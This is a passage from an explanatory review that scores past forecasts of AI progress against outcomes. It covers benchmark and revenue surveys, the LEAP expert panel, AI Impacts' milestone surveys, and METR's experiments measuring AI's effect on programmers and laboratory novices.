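The trend rule would have done better here, given good data. The survey's background notes put OpenAI at $1.6 billion in December 2023 and Anthropic at $0.1 billion that September. The combined total then grew by a factor of 3.8, from about $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion. Repeating that growth gives $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer than the crowd's forecast.

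Respondents erred in the other direction on public concern, which they overestimated. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.45% gave answers about advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. Predicting no change from 2024 would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by nearly 1.4.

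The respondents greatly underestimated AI's commercial effect and overestimated its political one, which doesn't fit the common view that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse outside benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, and the revenue figures seem to support this.

### Intervals and timelines

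Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each numerical question, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

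Across all 906 intervals, about 77.5% contained the actual outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. This is much better than the crowd did on the 2021 Metaculus questions, where its ranges were far too narrow.

This result has two limitations. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The 906 intervals were also scored against only seven outcomes. If OpenAI's revenue had grown a little more slowly, dozens of the misses would have been hits.

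Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the second group's averaged 0.059, on a scale where individual totals ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

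The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, AI would "naively" seem to be on track for that date. But respondents who expected human-level AI later predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines differ by decades largely because Erdil doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

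### One forecaster's review of her own answers

Cotra, who had cited Steinhardt's contest as evidence that progress kept surprising people, came third in the 2025 survey. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she says she registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 outscored earlier models.

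Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion, barely better than the crowd's. She first thought she had misread the question as asking about total revenue for 2025, which did come to roughly $17 billion. Then she realised she had multiplied the survey's annualised figure by a growth rate that seemed reasonable, so misreading the question couldn't have caused the error.

Cotra notes that her errors were the opposite of the usual story and of her own impression of her earlier mistakes, which she couldn't check because she had never written down her earlier forecasts precisely enough. This is one person's record on 11 questions, but it shows that a forecaster could be too high on most of the benchmarks and still finish near the top in a year when the crowd's median was too low on four out of five.

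### How the expert panel works

The AI Digest respondents volunteered, and most were fairly junior. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to get forecasts from the people policymakers would consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys, or waves. Of the experts invited, 339 completed at least one wave: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

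Each wave has five or six questions with written resolution criteria. For most quantities, participants give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and repeat questions, so researchers will be able to track how the same people change their minds.

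Recruiting experts was hard, and only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the over-represented groups and more to the others, which barely changed the results. However, reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, people who find AI exciting may be more willing to fill in monthly surveys about it.

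The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and the uncertainty that each expert expressed accounted for the rest. The median expert expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies and faster progress than the public. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but tended to give slightly lower forecasts where they differed.

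### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best accuracy to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the question resolves to the best score, the result can't be lower than 33%.

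The gap looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% is five. The experts' 14% is about two. When the survey was open, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 problems about 5% of the time. Many models take the test and only the best result counts, so the chance that at least one does this well is higher, about 39% with ten independent attempts. But GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, before there had been many attempts, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experts probably underestimated how quickly models would improve on these problems, although 15 problems are too few to measure by how much.

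The eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about METR's 80% time horizon. This measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need for them. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

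The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and five-sixths of the increase that experts expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. The experts had forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. Their forecast looks low because a single model release produced most of the expected increase.

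The median expert gave even odds that some model would reach a horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. So the experts expected the trend to hold through the end of 2026 and then slow sharply. Superforecasters said 2028, which means they expected faster progress than the experts on this question, though they had expected slower progress in the 2022 tournament.

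Panel members have also slightly raised their average rating of AI's long-term impact. In the first and eighth waves, they rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual ratings changed more than these averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

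The panel's biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the forecast. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more. In November 2026, AI helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

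A 60% forecast that an event will happen by 2040 gets a fairly good Brier score of 0.16 if it does. But the same experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20%, which scores 0.64. If that 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, only about 5% falls in the period up to November 2026. Experts who gave 60% for 2040 were right that the event was more likely than not, but most of them expected it to happen much later than it did.

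The FrontierMath results are similar. When the panel answered, the best score was 19%, and the median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%. By the end of 2025, the best score was 40.7%, so AI had made almost 40% of the expected five-year gain in about six months.

### Why the first results to arrive are skewed

All of these comparisons suggest that progress has been faster than the experts expected. But hardly any LEAP forecasts could have proved too high yet, so the comparisons don't show that LEAP forecasts are generally too low.

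Most of the questions are about what a record will be by some date, or whether something will have happened by then. As with Metaculus's date questions, fast progress can show that a forecast was too low at any time, but no one can tell that it was too high until the deadline. Suppose a panel makes 20 forecasts of year-end records and its medians are perfectly calibrated, so ten records will end up above the forecast and ten below. By August, perhaps five records have already passed their forecasts. A review at that point would find five underestimates and no overestimates, but five underestimates out of 20 forecasts are not evidence of bias.

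When Binksmith and colleagues published their interim report on the AI Digest survey in May 2025, every settled result pointed to fast progress. Two of the risk questions had already resolved yes, o3 had scored above the early FrontierMath forecasts, and a model had passed the median human expert on RE-Bench. The overestimates, on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, became clear only at the end of the year.

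LEAP had completed ten waves by July 2026, with five or six questions in each, so the comparisons above cover less than a tenth of what the panel has forecast. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated median about half the time, but rarely within weeks of a survey that asked about the following year, as happened with LiveCodeBench Pro. The early results are therefore a good reason to think that the experts underestimated progress in programming and mathematics, where AI has been moving fastest, but they provide very little evidence about the panel's forecasts for electricity use, drug discovery or driverless taxis.

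Cotra's predictions for 2026 can also be assessed using the correction from the 2021 Metaculus analysis, which compares the number of events so far with the number the forecaster would have expected by now. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked all ten in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), with two AI models helping her judge.

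AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a passable visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. It seemed on track to make a four-minute film, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. AI hadn't clearly managed any of the harder tasks. She thought it had met the mathematics task, writing a paper fit for a top journal, "in spirit", but some readers doubted that a model could explain its results well enough. AI was a long way from being able to organise a wedding.

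Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities don't clearly support this. If each uncompleted task were equally likely to be completed at any point in the year, an 80% chance by December would mean a 62% chance by mid-August, and 20% would mean about 13%. She should then have expected AI to complete 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by mid-August, or nearly four in all. The actual count was between two and four. If she expected progress to speed up during the year, she would have predicted fewer by August, and the result would be a little more surprising. Ten tasks are too few to tell. Cotra also points out that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

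There is better evidence that her forecast for software tasks was too low. She was forecasting METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which was just under five hours in January. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the trend. In March, she reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Even if her January forecast is far too low, the benchmark might not be able to show it.

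### Forecasts due for scoring

The next full set of one-year results will come from AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Cotra has forecast some of the same quantities. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, the same figure that proved too high for 2025.

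Some LEAP questions are also close to resolving. The fifth wave included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced a probable tie in July. In the ninth wave, experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). On 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The question stayed open because Anthropic had already released both models.

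Other recent LEAP questions will take much longer to resolve. The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was mainly about health, growth and life satisfaction, with some forecasts extending to 2100. Participants gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other. An exception is how much American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, which the median expert put at about $450 for 2026.

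## Dates that AI researchers gave for future milestones

LEAP began in 2025, so most of its forecasts can't be checked yet. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach dozens of milestones, and many of the dates the researchers gave have now passed. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists mostly quote the surveys on when AI will outdo people at everything, which nobody can check yet. The answers about narrower tasks get less attention, but they are better evidence of how well researchers forecast.

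### From three answers to one date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which went to researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second, which covered the same conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which added four more venues and offered participants $50.

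| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Most researchers invited to the surveys did not reply. In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts had no clear relationship with the dates people gave, so the low response from highly cited researchers may not have affected the results much. The dates varied more with where people had studied. In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task within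 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America expected it within 74 years.

For each milestone, a researcher gave three points, such as the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year *t* at which the average of all respondents' curves, *F*(*t*), reaches 50%. It can differ considerably from the typical answer. For the task of working out the physical laws of a virtual world, the median answer among researchers asked for a year was 10 years, but the averaged curve reached 50% only after 14.8 years. These figures give dates of 2026 and 2031, and people can quote either as the survey's "median date".

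The samples for individual tasks were also small in 2016. Each researcher saw only a few of the 32 tasks, so between 24 and 52 people answered each one. By 2023, around 250 people answered each task.

### Eight milestones and what happened

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The outcomes in the first six rows below are based on his judgments. The forecast dates come from the averaged curves. The last row is from the 2023 survey, and the others are from the 2016 survey.

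| Task (wording shortened) | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Happened in 2019 |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms, given a specification and examples | Mid-2024 | Happened by February 2023 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into realistic video from a very different angle | Early 2028 | Happened by February 2023 |
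| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best humans | Mid-2019 | Had not happened by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Had not happened by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, given video of the screen | Mid-2022 | Had not happened by February 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Happened by November 2025 |
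| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without more human input | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The poker forecast was accurate to within about six months. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019.

The two largest errors are in mathematics, and both dates were about 24 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It is debatable whether AI worked on the Riemann hypothesis "without more input from humans", as the question required. But even if a fully independent solution took another five years, the median date would still be almost two decades too late. LEAP's experts, who answered a similar question in 2025, also mostly expected a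 long wait.

Two of the three late milestones are games, StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds, and the definition of "feasible" makes them hard to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft 2 players in 2019, but it received game information through a software interface instead of from video. A determined lab might have closed that gap within a year, but labs had little commercial reason to try, and even less with Angry Birds. Forecasters may therefore have misjudged researchers' interest in these games more than their technical ability. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, the third milestone, because a robot that folded clothes at human speed would have had many buyers.

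These eight tasks were chosen because their outcomes are clear, so they can't give a success rate for the forecasts as a whole. They do fit the pattern Levermore found across the whole list, where progress was faster than researchers expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

### Scoring all 32 tasks

Levermore counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine that the researchers had expected. Many of the verdicts were debatable, so he gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number. The survey was about six and a half years old by then, but he used the probabilities that researchers had given for five and a half years ahead, to allow a year for labs to build what was already feasible.

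He didn't fit curves. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10, he counted the forecast as 10%. This put 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, seven at 50%, of which three happened, and one at 90%, which happened. The Brier score is then

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore called this a fairly good job, and the researchers did score better than a forecast of 50% for every task would have. But giving every task a 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the researchers. Rounding down worsened the researchers' score slightly. Levermore roughly estimated that they really meant about 17% on average for the 24 low tasks, and using that figure improves their score to 0.20.

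Changing the verdict on a single task can move the score by as much as the differences in these comparisons. For a task with a 10% forecast, the change is 0.025. The score was first 0.19, and rose to 0.21 after two verdicts changed, on StarCraft and on whether AI could explain its moves in computer games. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI achieved the task, so the whole increase came from the other task.

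Levermore also checked whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score, 0.31, but he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Four of the eight tasks with forecasts of 50% or more were achieved, against six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 19% of the time. The researchers probably had some idea of the order, but 32 tasks are too few to be sure.

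In his other test, multiplying all the researchers' predicted times by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24. He took this as evidence that their overall pace was about right. However, for 13 of the 32 tasks, the median time given for a 10% chance was exactly five years, just inside his cut-off. Multiplying by 1.2 moves all 13 to six years, past the cut-off, so rounding explains part of the worse score.

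Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another scoring of the 2016 milestones, found that researchers had dated six too early and six too late, and that the errors were small. It used the typical answers instead of the averaged curves, so its date for the virtual-world task is 2026. Like Levermore's count, it found no overall lean toward early or late dates. The small errors are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a milestone predicted for 2019 could be only a few years late by 2023, and the biggest errors in the other direction, such as the one on the Putnam, were not yet known. Both scorings also have the early-resolution bias that affected Metaculus's date questions.

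### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace's team gave half of the researchers probabilities and asked for years ("When will this have a 50% chance?"). They gave the other half years and asked for probabilities ("How likely is this within 10 years?"). Anyone with a settled view should give matching answers, because both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time. The two groups' medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) often don't match.

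| Task | Asked for a year: 50% chance after | Asked for a probability: chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 7 years | 25% | 50% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 years | 27.5% | 50% |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 6 years | 40% | 75% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 years | 50% | 60% |
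| Imitate a particular artist's songs convincingly | 10 years | 60% | 75% |

One group of researchers gave a median date of 2023 for the history essay, and the other gave 2036. The earlier date was about right. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on an advanced high-school exam in American history, which includes essays.

AI Impacts says people consistently give later dates when asked for probabilities rather than years. Levermore checked ten tasks and found this in only five, with no difference in three and earlier dates in two. The effect is much clearer for the broadest question. In 2023, researchers asked for a year gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task within 17 years (by 2040), while those asked for probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years (by 2057). Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally to get the headline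 date of 2047, because they don't know which wording is more accurate.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks has an even larger effect. The 2023 date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. In 2016, researchers asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People asked about occupations had just thought through specific jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and may have had physical work or actual adoption in mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

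Many of the researchers probably had no date in mind and worked one out on the spot, using the numbers in the question as a guide. If they had held firm beliefs, their answers would not have shifted by decades when the wording changed. A larger sample doesn't remove this effect of wording. The 2047 date is a precise average because it draws on 1,714 answers, but it combines two wordings whose results differ by 17 years.

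The ten-year forecasts in the 2016 survey came due in mid-2026, so the two question wordings can now be compared for accuracy. Among researchers asked how likely each task was to be feasible "within 10 years", the median probabilities add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks. The years given by the researchers who were asked for a year instead imply at least 18. At least 12 tasks had become feasible, including Levermore's ten, the Putnam and the history essay. The remaining 20 include telephone banking, reading text aloud like a voice actor, and translating as well as an untrained bilingual person. If four or more of those 20 were also feasible by mid-2026, which seems likely, asking for a year produced the more accurate total.

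### Why the 2047 date has no score

A median date of 2047 means that researchers, on average, gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2047. Arrival in either 2035 or 2060 would be consistent with that forecast. Even after the milestone arrives, a proper score would depend on the whole probability distribution and would cover only one outcome.

These forecasts can be scored only for dates that have passed. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2025. Machines didn't, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. A forecast of 0% would have scored 0, and a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04. These scores differ little, even though the three forecasts reflect quite different views of the future.

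The date by which researchers gave the milestone a 50% chance stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also reported 2060, from a 2019 survey with different wording. The date then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the 2022 survey's probability curve rose steadily between its published points, the chance researchers gave for 2047 increased from about one in three to one in two.

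The median would normally move later as years pass without the event, because the earliest predicted dates drop out. It moved much earlier instead, so the researchers must have been surprised by how fast AI was advancing, and they later judged the 2022 date too late. The newer sample was broader, but people from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The 2047 date may also be wrong, and a further revision could move it either way. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the results of the 2024 survey had not yet been released in October 2025.

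Researchers' predicted dates for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates in the second survey and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year.

### Older predictions of human-level AI

The dates given in some predictions of human-level AI have already passed. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* reports widespread over-optimism in the field's early days. It quotes a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 40 years after that prediction.

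In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a general pattern in predictions about AI. They started with 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute, a research organisation, had collected from papers, books and public statements going back to 1950. They could turn 95 of these into a single date for human-level AI. If a prediction gave a range, they used the midpoint, and if it gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, they used that date unchanged.

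Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and both resembled predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add little, and people still cite the study for this conclusion.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Grace pointed out that the published dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of several methods. This would have classed an AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert, and could have classed a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Groups mixed in this way would look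 similar even if experts and non-experts disagreed sharply. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it has a selection problem. People who expect human-level AI in a century, or have no idea when it will come, have less reason to publish a date, so the dataset may describe people who make public predictions better than the field as a whole. Surveys reduce this problem by approaching researchers who hadn't volunteered a view, though most of those contacted don't reply.

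The expired predictions are also biased in the opposite direction from the milestones in Grace's surveys. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and nobody could yet show that any later prediction was too late. Even if the 95 dates had been scattered evenly around the true one, every failure known by 2012 would have been too optimistic.

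## Predictions of AI's effects compared with measured results

Most of the forecasts so far have been about what AI systems would be able to do. Since 2025, a few research groups have collected predictions about how much these systems help people with their work, then run experiments to measure it. An experiment produces a result on schedule whether AI progress is fast or slow, so these predictions avoid the early-resolution bias that affects questions about dates.

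### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench and the time-horizon measurements, ran the best-known of these experiments in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

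Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR compared how long the two sets of tasks took, using the programmers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

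| Prediction | Change in completion time with AI | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 58 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| The programmers, before each task | −24% | 43 |
| The programmers, after the study | −20% | 39 |
| "No change" rule | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | – |

For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, and the machine learning experts expected them to need 62. With AI, the programmers took 119 minutes on average. The 95% interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small, but every group's prediction was far outside that range.

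The experts' errors are hard to blame on missing information, because METR had told them about the study's design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI. They had only a weak incentive to be accurate, though. METR asked them for the time without AI divided by the time with AI, and offered most of them

Payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − error²))

The measured ratio was about 0.84. A prediction of a 38% saving, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.61, would still have earned $20, while a prediction of no change would have earned $49. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the payment rule isn't proper. Payments can't fall below zero, so once the error reaches 1, a larger error doesn't reduce the payment further.

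The programmers badly misjudged AI's average effect, but their forecasts were somewhat accurate about differences between tasks. Their predicted times had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most.

Using the tools for months barely changed the programmers' estimate, probably because they never did the same task both with and without AI and so couldn't compare the times. Their optimism may have contributed to the slowdown, since they were free not to use AI. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes, along with the programmers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects.

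An earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had the opposite result. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that participants finished a small, standardised programming task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been right. Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the trials to the complexity of the work.

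### Why the slowdown does not describe current tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

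METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their times hard to record.

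The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 models and programmers who knew their projects very well. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The returning programmers' 18% time saving is fairly close to the 24% that the original group had forecast months earlier. The original group may have been wrong mostly about timing, but the data are too noisy to establish that.

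Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they measure what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. They thought AI had increased the value of their work by less, multiplying it by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Repeating the survey in March 2027 would show whether their new estimate matched their forecast, but not whether the forecast or the later estimate was right. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people, its own 2025 trial.

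### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers also collected forecasts for a 2025 trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked for eight weeks without guidance. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could use both. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks.

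The trial had already started when its organisers approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, but the forecasters answered before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the medians for 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 included 30 biosecurity experts, whose forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

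| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The measured percentages represent five of 76 people in the internet-only group and four of 77 in the group with language models. With numbers this small, the result for the language-model group is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters' 27% is well above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is also too high. For the internet-only group, the plausible range is about 2% to 15%, so only the virologists' forecast was clearly wrong.

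Whether the forecasters overestimated the relative benefit of AI is less clear. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes all three forecast ratios in the table. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but a later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit, with success about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is the closest to that estimate, although their forecasts of the success rates themselves were the least accurate. They seem to have overestimated beginners' ability more than AI's benefit.

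Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, whereas domain experts had done better on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. The differences between groups on the success rates were not statistically significant, although the groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of Parry and colleagues' resampled datasets.

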